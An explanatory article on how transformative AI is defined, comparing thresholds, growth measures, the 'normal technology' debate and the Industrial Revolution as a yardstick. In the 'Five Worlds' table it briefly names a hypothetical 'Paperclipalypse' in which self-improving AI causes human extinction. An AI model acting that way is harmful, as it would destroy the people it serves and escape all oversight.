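# What counts as transformative AI: definitions, thresholds and reference points

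## What the term is for and what a definition must fix

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that has a very large effect on the world. The term classifies AI by its effects on economies, governments and people's lives, regardless of how it works. Authors disagree about how large the effect must be, which changes their forecasts and whether they count AI already in use as transformative.

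The best-known definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which calls AI transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the term served a funder's needs. Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people a problem affects and how deeply, and it was willing to back unlikely projects if success would matter enough. Its staff had considered US policy reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but Karnofsky thought a larger scale was appropriate for AI. He compared AI's possible effects with the developments he thought had mattered most in history, the move to farming and the move to industry. Two such changes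 had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so he thought a third was at least possible.

Karnofsky also wanted to set aside debates with no bearing on impact, such as whether a machine could be conscious. Existing terms described ability, usually by comparison with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, so a single system could do accountancy, chemistry or legal drafting about as well as the people who do those jobs. In its strictest wording, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys, means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, does not qualify because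 it is superhuman at only one thing.

TAI was meant to be, for the most part, a looser term than any of these. It could include AI systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments but can do little else, because they might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky included such cases because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence, and because his view of how soon TAI could arrive depended on there being many routes to it. He added a longer list of qualifying systems to the short definition, and he conceded that both versions leave plenty of room for judgment.

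Avoiding the term AGI had another advantage, which has grown since. AGI has no agreed test. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that some people call Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, an AGI because a single model handles many different tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* instead sets the bar at the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that these differences did little harm while all AI fell far short of every definition. Today's systems meet some definitions and not others, and she points to serious people who say AGI has arrived and others who say it is a decade or more away.

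The distinction between ability and effect is also blurred. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions of AGI that are based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10% a year. Some definitions of TAI are instead based on ability.

### Four early wordings

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares Karnofsky's wording with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. The other three come from different kinds of work. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out a research agenda on how institutions should handle advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is about military power and uses the term in passing. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000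 American adults.

| Author | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | Comparable in what respect, and how closely; how much of the transition AI must cause |
| Dafoe, 2018 | "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power" | What makes a change radical; how likely "could" must be |
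| Horowitz, 2018 | AI able to "go beyond a narrow task" which still "falls short of achieving superintelligence" | Any effect on the world at all; how far beyond a narrow task |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | Advanced AI with long-term effects that "may be as profound as the industrial revolution" | Profound in what respect; how long the long term is |

Horowitz's definition differs from the others because it specifies a range of ability. He pictured AI on a continuum from AlphaGo to superintelligence and placed TAI somewhere in the middle, leaning towards AGI. A household robot that cooked and cleaned could fall within that range without measurably affecting the economy, while a superintelligence that transformed the world would fall outside it because it was too capable. That is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's purpose in introducing the term.

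The other three wordings concern effects, but they differ more than they seem to. Only Dafoe says which aspects of life have to change. He also deliberately sets a lower bar than Karnofsky, saying in a footnote that he means impacts of intermediate size. Zhang and Dafoe keep the Industrial Revolution as the standard but write "may be", so a system might qualify because of the effects it could have. Karnofsky's "precipitates" suggests a transition that AI actually sets off, although readers dispute exactly what the verb requires.

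### Five choices

These differences reflect five choices that anyone defining TAI has to make, openly or by default: what to measure, what to compare it with, how large the change must be, when it counts, and how much of it must be due to AI.

The quantity an author decides to measure is the yardstick. A common one is gross world product (GWP), the total economic output of the world in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next: if output goes from 100 to 102, growth is 2%. Small differences in growth rates hide large differences in outcome, and doubling times make them visible. At a steady yearly rate g, output doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Solving for T gives

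T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

According to a question about TAI on the forecasting platform Metaculus, world economic growth was roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% after the middle of the nineteenth century. The doubling time therefore fell from about 690 years to about 70. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

Economists also use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. To find its growth rate, they take the growth of output and subtract the growth of capital and of labour, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3%, hours worked grow by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 for TFP. The choice between GWP and TFP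 matters for AI because a boom in data-centre construction can raise output by adding capital while TFP barely moves. An economist using GWP and one using TFP could therefore read the same national accounts and disagree about whether AI had a remarkable effect.

Other measures of AI's impact are unrelated to economic output. Dafoe's "power" includes the security of a country's nuclear deterrent and a government's ability to repress its citizens. An AI that made dictatorship permanent would have an enormous effect on power in this sense but might not change GWP growth.

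A measurement also needs a reference point. Karnofsky used two episodes from history. A definition could instead use the present, in which the world economy grows by a few per cent a year, or an imagined future in which machines do most of the inventing. Two terms associated with that future are "intelligence explosion" and "singularity". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do the next round of research better and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and Toner names fully automated AI research as a development that could start one. A toy calculation shows why people describe the idea in such strong terms. If one generation of AI takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years. The sum never exceeds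 two, so in theory an unlimited number of generations could arrive within two years. Real research would run into limits long before then, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take. The singularity is the name for a period when machines far beyond human ability drive change faster than people can follow. The writer Vernor Vinge tied the word to superhuman AI in a 1993 essay.

The threshold is how large a change AI must cause to count as transformative. Early authors mostly described it with adjectives. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, an earlier version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper, reports that some people mean a change on the level of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean one on the level of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one with many uses and wide spillovers that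 keeps improving after its introduction. It gave households light and telephones, and it powered factory motors. Nuclear weapons changed war completely but have too few uses to be a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later proposed three levels of transformation to distinguish such cases.

A definition must fix when TAI counts as having arrived, which is easy to overlook. An AI able to do the work of every scientist might exist in a laboratory for years before firms used it widely, and its effects would take even longer to appear in economic statistics. Two authors who agreed on these events could still date TAI differently, one from when the AI was developed and the other from when its effects appeared in the statistics.

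The last choice is how to credit AI for changes it only helped to cause. Suppose AI systems help engineers design a cheap fusion reactor, and cheap power then doubles the growth of the world economy. The early definitions give no rule for deciding whether AI or fusion transformed the world. The Industrial Revolution is little help as a precedent, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any one technology caused it alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused it, perhaps together with other changes in society.

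### Why no single definition has won

People use the term for different purposes. A funder looking for the largest possible stakes does not want to miss an unusual route to them, so a broad and somewhat vague definition does little harm. Karnofsky could tolerate a definition that relied on readers' own judgment because nobody had to use it to settle a bet.

A question on a forecasting site must resolve one way or the other, ideally by a published number. The Metaculus question with the growth figures starts from a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had, and then turns to GWP. Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) appears on the site alongside a question about the year in which the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest earlier level. The GDP wording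 leaves little room for dispute, and a rebound from a slump cannot trigger it, because the comparison is with the previous peak. But a forecaster who adopts it has to ignore any transformation that does not show up in GDP, and Toner reports that some of those who have thought most about radical change consider such a transformation possible.

An economist building a model has a related problem, because the model needs a variable such as the share of tasks that machines perform, the wage, or output per worker. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that economists generally expect the broader economic effects of AI to come through the automation of labour. A model of automation has no obvious place for a surveillance state or a failed nuclear deterrent. Omitting them is reasonable in a model, but it becomes a problem when readers take the model's threshold for a general definition.

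Policymakers have reason to worry about changes much smaller than a new Industrial Revolution, such as the loss of a country's main industry. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations report for policymakers in the European Union, reviews definitions ranging from the reorganisation of single industries to Karnofsky's. It notes the lack of clarity and adopts Dafoe's broader wording.

Firms and governments have also used the word for products already on sale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a 2018 report from the consultancy Deloitte on how AI "is transforming" finance, and a White House statement from the same year that AI was quickly transforming American life. Neither set a threshold. Open Philanthropy, which uses a stricter definition, said in a later note that most people who encountered that definition misunderstood it. It partly blamed loose popular talk of a "4th industrial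 revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller.

Dafoe considered whether everyone should adopt the strict meaning and decided against it. He granted that a wide definition may draw attention away from the most important effects and dilute researchers' efforts. But most discussion of AI's impact concerns changes smaller than the Industrial Revolution, and researchers who insist on the larger scale cut themselves off from that discussion. They may also overlook major changes that start small. Dafoe wrote that most people who saw the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary. Karnofsky's reasons for a high bar are just as sound for a funder that must choose among causes. Because the two definitions serve different purposes, better evidence about AI would not prove either wrong.

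## Compared with the ordinary world or with a singularity

Two people who expect the same effects from AI can still disagree about whether it is transformative, because they compare those effects with different things. One might compare them with ordinary life and ordinary technical progress, where a rich economy grows by about 2% a year and a new invention takes decades to spread, and the other with the singularity, when change becomes too fast for people to follow. We can call these the mundane-world reference point and the singularity reference point, though neither is an established term. Writers on AI rarely state which comparison they are making, so readers have to infer it from words such as "slow", "modest" and "normal".

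The singularity is harder to define than the ordinary world, which economists have long measured, as the history in Fisher and Severini (2025), *Making AI Inevitable*, shows. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, and in 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity in the mid-2040s. He accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but argues that each one makes a steeper rise possible for the next, which keeps overall progress exponential. Fisher and Severini mention at least nine overlapping theories of what the singularity would be, including an explosion of machine intelligence and a merger of people with machines. None of this provides a number to measure against, so authors who want one often use economic growth of 30%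 a year or more.

### Half a percentage point a year

Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, estimates that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Cowen is an economist, and he calls the figure "very much a guess". Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and grows by 2.5% with it. After 30 years the economy with AI is larger by a factor of

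(1.025 / 1.02)^30 ≈ 1.16.

An economy that starts at 100 reaches about 181 without AI and about 210 with it. The difference is more than a quarter of the economy's initial output, and it recurs every year and keeps growing. Compared with the ordinary world, this extra output is an enormous contribution from one technology.

It is very small compared with a singularity. At 30% annual growth, the same economy would grow from 100 to about 262,000 in 30 years. On a chart tall enough to show that figure, 181 and 210 would look the same.

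The length of time matters as well. Cowen's extra half point of annual growth makes the economy 0.5% larger than it would otherwise be after one year, 5% larger after ten and 63% larger after a century. He expects the world to be very different in a few decades, but he also expects that people who do not follow the news closely may not notice huge changes from one year to the next. "Slow" in his title describes take-off, the progress from today's AI to vastly more capable systems, so he is answering people who expect something like a singularity. He is optimistic about the models themselves.

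Cowen's reasons for a low number concern limits outside the AI models. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator would still approve them at its usual pace. Sectors that improve slowly, such as government and universities, also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, because the products of faster-improving sectors become cheap. And US growth has stayed near 2% through depressions, wars and a complete change of technology. Cowen admits that he cannot fully explain this stability, and he thinks anyone else who can't should be wary of predicting a rate far from 2%.

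### What "normal" means

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for expecting gradual change. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal" in the same sentence. The two labels are compatible because the paper uses "normal" to oppose the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

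Many readers took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that AI was unimportant. In a guide on their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They consider their expectations about AI and jobs more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, shows how much disruption the word "normal" can cover. Speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and years of unsafe use before regulators catch up are all normal in the history of technology, though someone living through all of them at once would probably not describe it that way.

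Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades because a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Researchers invent the method, firms build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then adjust. Each stage can go only so fast. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

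Electric power is their historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. The early figures on generative AI fit this pattern. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used it, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

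In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang use "transformative" in both senses. They note that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. The transformative AI of their title would push growth above that rate, and they doubt it is close. Yet they also think AI can be transformative "in the same way the internet was". They would consider AI important and exciting if it turned out like the steam engine, which falls short of the bar in their title but might well meet Karnofsky's. A reader who sees only the title could think they expect little from AI.

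Some of the essay's technical evidence is out of date. Ramani and Wang took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that larger models were losing their appeal, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5. The essay's economic argument is about bottlenecks, and better models alone are not enough to refute it.

### Why great inventions barely show in growth figures

*The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu about AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Clancy agrees that such AI would be transformative. But he points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers were too, and nobody could find them on a chart of US growth, which has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century.

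That chart may mean that each invention mattered less to the economy than people suppose, or that growth would have fallen below 2% without a steady supply of great inventions. The economist Timothy Taylor raises the second possibility on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). If that is right, AI could do as much as electricity did and still leave the growth rate unchanged. Cowen's extra half point would then be more impressive than it looks, because it would come on top of a baseline that already includes growth from inventions like these.

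Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He considers faster growth "distinctly possible" but thinks weak links will delay most of the gains. A weak link is a step that holds back everything that depends on it, however well the other steps work. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. Computing has weak links too. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

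A standard formula shows how tightly weak links can bind. Suppose tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When tasks are bottlenecks for each other, σ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a tighter bottleneck. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

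Automating a larger share of inputs brings a larger gain, but the size of the gain depends heavily on σ. Taylor reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, but GDP doubles when σ is 0.5. Spread over 35 years, a 19% gain is about half a percentage point of growth a year, which matches Cowen's guess.

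Taylor concludes that the effect on growth will be modest "for a decade or two", but Jones's own range is wider. Jones studies the historical side with Christopher Tonetti in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which estimates that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation is beneficial mainly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The benefit therefore builds up after a task is automated, as the machine keeps improving. Even so, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in less than six years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

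Clancy applies the same reasoning to invention, using a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose a new technology requires a great many tasks, all of which must be completed. If machines take over half of them, the other half still takes as long as before unless the displaced workers help with it. Progress speeds up only if they do, and the remaining work then takes half the time. If machines instead take over 1% of the tasks each year, while research becomes harder and each task needs 1% more hours, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2% even though automation continues. For growth to rise above that rate, the economy has to automate much faster or automate everything.

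Besiroglu expects automation to happen much faster. Firms can add digital workers as quickly as they can buy chips, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. He thinks AI could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if it never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. This is possible under the formula. With σ at 0.5, free machine labour in three-quarters of tasks multiplies output by four. If all the displaced workers then move into the remaining quarter, and those tasks need only labour, output multiplies by four again, to sixteen times its original level.

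A sixteenfold gain means growth of about 20% a year if it takes 15 years, but less than 3% a year if it takes a century. Besiroglu therefore argues that a sceptic must show that automation would take something like a century. Clancy answers with a long list of small obstacles: crops take time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, professions require licences, and audiences want human performers. AI's effort can also go into contests that leave nobody better off, such as rival advertising campaigns. Besiroglu replies that researchers with vast resources could run many experiments at once, and that gains on this scale would put great pressure on governments to change the rules. Clancy rightly finds much of that speculative, but his list gives no way to tell how long each obstacle would last.

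### The case that AI is abnormal

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI very quickly becomes superhuman. The two sides disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years of its 2025 reply and thinks the resulting systems would far exceed most estimates of AI's limits.

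The group also disputes that adoption has to be slow. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the most eager users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a survey by the American Medical Association, which found that most doctors use AI but counted transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is using a new technology but has not handed her job to it, and counts of users don't show how much this kind of use matters.

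Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speed limit is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project makes the good reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The slow progress of self-driving cars may therefore show only that the AI of the time needed far more practice than people do, and later AI may need less.

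The strongest part of the reply is that the group's scenario can begin without hospitals or courts adopting AI. It does require AI companies to adopt it, and they use their own latest models as soon as they have them. The history of slow adoption therefore offers little reassurance about what happens inside those companies. It still applies outside them, where the group relies partly on superintelligent AI helping to reduce bureaucratic delays, which nobody can test yet.

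Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside AI systems, so a better design cannot remove them. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

### Is there anything in between?

Some people who expect superintelligence go further and deny that there is any stable middle between the ordinary world and a singularity. They think AI progress will either stall, because it reaches a limit or governments stop it, or lead to superintelligence and a radically strange future. They therefore see no point in planning for a world in which AI has transformed technology while parliaments, markets and lobby groups carry on as usual. An AI as general as a person could also run lobbying campaigns, draft laws and advise regulators, so it would be odd to predict that such an AI will perfect laboratory-grown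 meat but that approval to sell it will still take 20 years.

This is a fair objection to many forecasts. A forecaster who assumes that AI can do everything people do needs a reason to think human institutions will stay the same. Weak links may be such a reason, but the forecaster has to explain why.

The argument is weaker as a claim about all possible futures. It assumes that transformative AI must be fully general, but Karnofsky's definition deliberately includes systems that can do research and little else. Such a system might produce a century's worth of new materials and medicines without being able to run an election campaign. Defining transformative AI as fully general excludes much of the range between the ordinary world and a singularity. Governments can also bring about something between a halt and a singularity by stopping AI in some fields and allowing it in others.

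The word "stable" raises another difficulty, because a middle period can matter without lasting forever. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, and they compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to foresee computers. The AI Futures Project guesses from a comparison of this kind that Narayanan and Kapoor have 50 to 100 years in mind, though they have given no figure. Fifty years would cover most people's working lives. The argument could therefore be right about where AI eventually leads and still be a poor guide to the next three decades.

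Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of a middle position because they think their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. Anyone who combines parts of both may therefore end up contradicting themselves. This is a sensible warning to theorists, but events could still fall between what the two theories predict, as growth of 13% a year would.

### Two questions in one word

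In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak separate the issues by sketching five possible futures. They do not assign probabilities to these futures, and they allow that the real one could be a mixture or could move from one world to another.

| World | What happens | Does AI matter a great deal? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did | No, though it has some impact | Yes |
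| Futurama | AI brings a revolution like the industrial one and remains a tool, mostly for good | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Dystopia | A revolution of similar size brings surveillance, job losses and inequality | Yes | Yes |
| Singularia | Self-improving AI acts like a benevolent god | Yes | No |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AI causes human extinction | Yes | No |

The comparison with the ordinary world corresponds to the question of whether AI matters a great deal, and the comparison with a singularity to the question of whether civilisation recognisably continues. Karnofsky's definition requires a yes to the first question and allows either answer to the second, so AI is transformative in four of the five worlds. Aaronson and Barak describe the revolution in Futurama as comparable to the scientific, industrial or information revolutions, "but 'merely' those", a qualification that makes sense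 only if the comparison is with a singularity.

Keeping the questions apart also shows why people misunderstand each other about policy. Two people who both call AI transformative may want opposite laws because they answer the second question differently. In Futurama, Aaronson and Barak would use regulation to stop a few companies or governments from gathering too much power, which means spreading access to AI more than restricting it. In a world heading for Paperclipalypse, they think ordinary rules would delay the outcome by a few years at best.

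### Which disagreements remain

Some apparent disputes disappear, without any new evidence, once everyone says what they are comparing AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal and Jones calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but all three expect a very large effect that arrives slowly because the rest of the economy has to catch up. Cowen's descriptions of "slow" change and a "very different" world are also consistent.

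The dispute over explosive growth is different because it is about what will happen, and both sides can state their predictions on the same scale. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, kept up for at least a decade. If AI can do most human tasks, he puts the chance at 65%. Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%, and in most of those cases he expects growth close to the threshold. He is clear about how much change the threshold implies: at 20% a year, a decade would hold about 90 years of ordinary progress, enough in the past to go from covered wagons to rockets.

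Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones in the same way. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Both figures are revolutionary compared with the ordinary world, and the gap between them would be the same with any other reference point.

A survey of forecasts suggests that this kind of disagreement is common among experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in forecasts into the parts that different beliefs account for. It found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI would progress. If so, much of the disagreement would remain even if experts agreed completely about future AI systems.

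Fisher and Severini think the wider debate depends more on how people understand the history of technology than on the technology itself. The disagreement between Clancy and Besiroglu supports this. Besiroglu looks back 10,000 years and sees growth speed up after farming and again after industry, so another acceleration seems to him almost the historical norm. Clancy looks at the last century, when machines took over one job after another and the growth rate barely changed. Both describe the history accurately, but it doesn't show which period is the better guide to AI.

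Market prices offer some evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth. If investors expected enormous wealth soon, or an early death, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Ramani and Wang cite work from 2023 that found low real interest rates over 10, 30 and 50 years, and Cowen still saw no sign of rapid transformation in market prices in early 2025. This suggests that most investors did not expect explosive growth at the time. It is weaker evidence about whether they were right, since they had no experience of such a change to learn from.

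Clancy suggested that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person has tripled, to see who was right. At 2% growth a year that would take about 55 years, and at 20% about six.

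## The Industrial Revolution and other technologies as yardsticks

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, whereas other definitions use a number. Anyone who applies his definition has to estimate how much the Industrial Revolution changed the world, and the estimate varies enormously depending on what is measured and over what period. In Britain, output per worker rose by about 16% in the first fifty years. Average income worldwide has risen more than thirtyfold since 1800.

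### Six measures over three thousand years

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to establish how much the Industrial Revolution changed human well-being. He listed what he considered the main aspects of well-being, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and charted the results up to 2000. The project grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, but he published it as a personal view.

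Muehlhauser settled on six measures. Life expectancy at birth stands for health, and GDP per head and the share of people in extreme poverty stand for economic well-being. Energy use per person (including food and raw materials as well as fuel) and a score for military power stand for people's ability to get things done. The share of people living in democracies stands for political freedom. He reasons that military power is relevant because a country able to drop bombs on the far side of the world within hours can also send passengers and goods there. Historians also have unusually good records of war.

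All six measures changed little for nearly three thousand years and then improved very quickly, starting soon after 1800. Life expectancy had stayed between about 25 and 30 years, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per head, in 1990 dollars adjusted for living costs, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

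Few other events show up on the chart. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population and the Second World War nearly 3%, yet neither changed the long-run direction of these measures. In his hypothetical example, a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the worldwide gain since the Industrial Revolution.

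The chart shows why Open Philanthropy thinks the phrase "4th industrial revolution" misleads readers about its definition of transformative AI. The phrase implies that there has already been a second and a third, but neither stands out on the chart. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) counts steam as the first, electricity as the second and information technology as the third. He thinks AI may bring a fourth "as groundbreaking as those that came before". By that standard, AI would only have to match computers. Electricity and computers helped to raise the lines on Muehlhauser's chart, but the climb began before either came into use.

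Historians also number industrial revolutions differently, so a label such as "fourth" doesn't indicate how large a transformation is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, cite a count of five technological transformations since 1770, in which the first two together make up the original Industrial Revolution.

Muehlhauser's data have large gaps. His estimates of energy use and military power cover only the leading regions of East and West. His line for democracy sits at zero before 1800 because the dataset behind it starts in that year. He found no long-run figures for happiness or social ties, and he abandoned an attempt to chart slavery, so he does not know whether it declined at the same time as his other measures improved. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the improvement, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong". These problems do little to weaken his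 main finding about the size of the improvement. Even if the ancient income figures were wrong by a factor of three, the later rise would still be enormous.

How sharply the Industrial Revolution broke with the past is less certain. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time on logarithmic scales. The Industrial Revolution falls almost perfectly on the trend. This suggests that the world economy had long been growing faster as it became larger, and that the Industrial Revolution continued the pattern. AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and has no considered view on the question.

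### The first fifty years

Muehlhauser dates the Industrial Revolution in Britain to roughly 1760 to 1830 and notes that the large gains in well-being took many more decades to build up. Economic historians find slow growth in the early period. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that British output per worker was 15.9% higher in 1820 than in 1770 and workers' real earnings were 11.6% higher, or about 0.3% and 0.2% a year. Other historians find faster growth in earnings, with two recent series showing rises of 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840.

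Total factor productivity also grew slowly. One of Crafts's two methods puts growth at less than 0.4% a year before 1830 and about 0.6% a year from 1830 to 1860. The other gives somewhat higher figures. The famous inventions had little effect on these averages at first because they reached only a few industries. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers.

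Some of those workers' lives changed completely while the averages barely moved. When machines made yarn cheap, demand for weavers soared, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom took over their work. By 1830 their pay was back at 75 pence, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Crafts thinks the small rise in earnings was a good result for its time because the population was growing so fast. Population growth had tripled, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next half-century. The older economy could not support even 0.5% without a fall in wages. He estimates that in earlier centuries the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%. If so, wages in 1820 were about 50% higher than they would have been without the economic changes of the period.

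Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much of British growth came from steam. He used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Steam could raise output per worker in two ways: each worker might have more steam power to use, or steam power might become cheaper to produce. To estimate the first effect, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income earned by steam engines. Between 1800 and 1830 horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the income share was 0.4%, so the contribution was

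0.004 × 3.9 ≈ 0.016 percentage points a year.

For the second effect, he calculated how much the economy saved as the cost of steam power fell. The table gives his later estimates, which add the two effects and cover steam railways as well as engines in mines and mills.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
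| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam accounted for only about a fifteenth of the growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, which averaged 0.31% a year. James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769, but water wheels still supplied as much power as steam in 1830. The early engines used too much coal. Watt's needed about 12.5 pounds of coal for work that had taken earlier engines 30, and high-pressure engines later cut this to 5. Crafts puts the annual cost of one steam horsepower in a textile mill at about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, and at £8 by 1870.

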